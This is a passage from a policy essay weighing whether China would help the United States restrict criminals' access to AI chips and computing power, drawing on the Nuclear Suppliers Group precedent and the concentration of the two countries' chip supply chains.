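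The Chinese government would have good reasons to deny criminals access to computing power. Gangs also defraud Chinese people, and in late 2023 Chinese pressure led authorities and armed groups in northern Myanmar to hand over tens of thousands of people suspected of fraud. This is weaker evidence of how China would treat a gang whose victims are all abroad. The Chinese government also uses private hackers and may not want rules that would expose them.

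Even a willing government would have trouble finding the criminals. According to Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), models in China process around 500 trillion tokens a day. Spread over 11 days, the Vapor Panda campaign would have accounted for at most one in 20,000 of those tokens.

Selling chips to partner governments, however, would bring China money and influence. Russia and Iran can't openly buy Nvidia's best chips, so they would have few alternatives to Huawei. China might still prefer to host models for them instead of selling them hardware, since it can switch off a service if relations go bad. An army would probably ask for the chips to avoid depending on a service that China could switch off.

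China already works with the United States in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for exporting nuclear technology. After joining in 2004, China built more reactors for Pakistan, which doesn't accept inspections of all its nuclear sites as the group's rules require. China said that an earlier agreement covered the reactors. A similar arrangement for chips might stop sales to buyers that neither government likes, but let each government make exceptions for its friends.

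Joint control would be feasible partly because China's chip supply chain is also concentrated, with Huawei, SMIC and CXMT in the positions that Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix hold elsewhere. The two governments could require sellers to identify buyers of more than a few hundred chips and share the names of those they refuse. Neither government would need to reveal what chips its own army owns. China's draft controls on exporting model weights suggest it is willing to restrict AI exports for its own reasons.

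The existing American controls are aimed at China, so Beijing could reasonably ask why it should help enforce a system that denies it lithography machines. Washington is unlikely to give up those controls in return for help against criminals. The two countries may also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Xu says that people in China may feel the risks of AI less strongly than Americans do, and that Chinese developers need to speed up until they can feel them too.

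An agreement limited to private buyers would be easier to reach than one covering states. Such an agreement could make it harder for a criminal group to order thousands of chips from either country, but it would do little to stop an order for 16 cards through a shell company.
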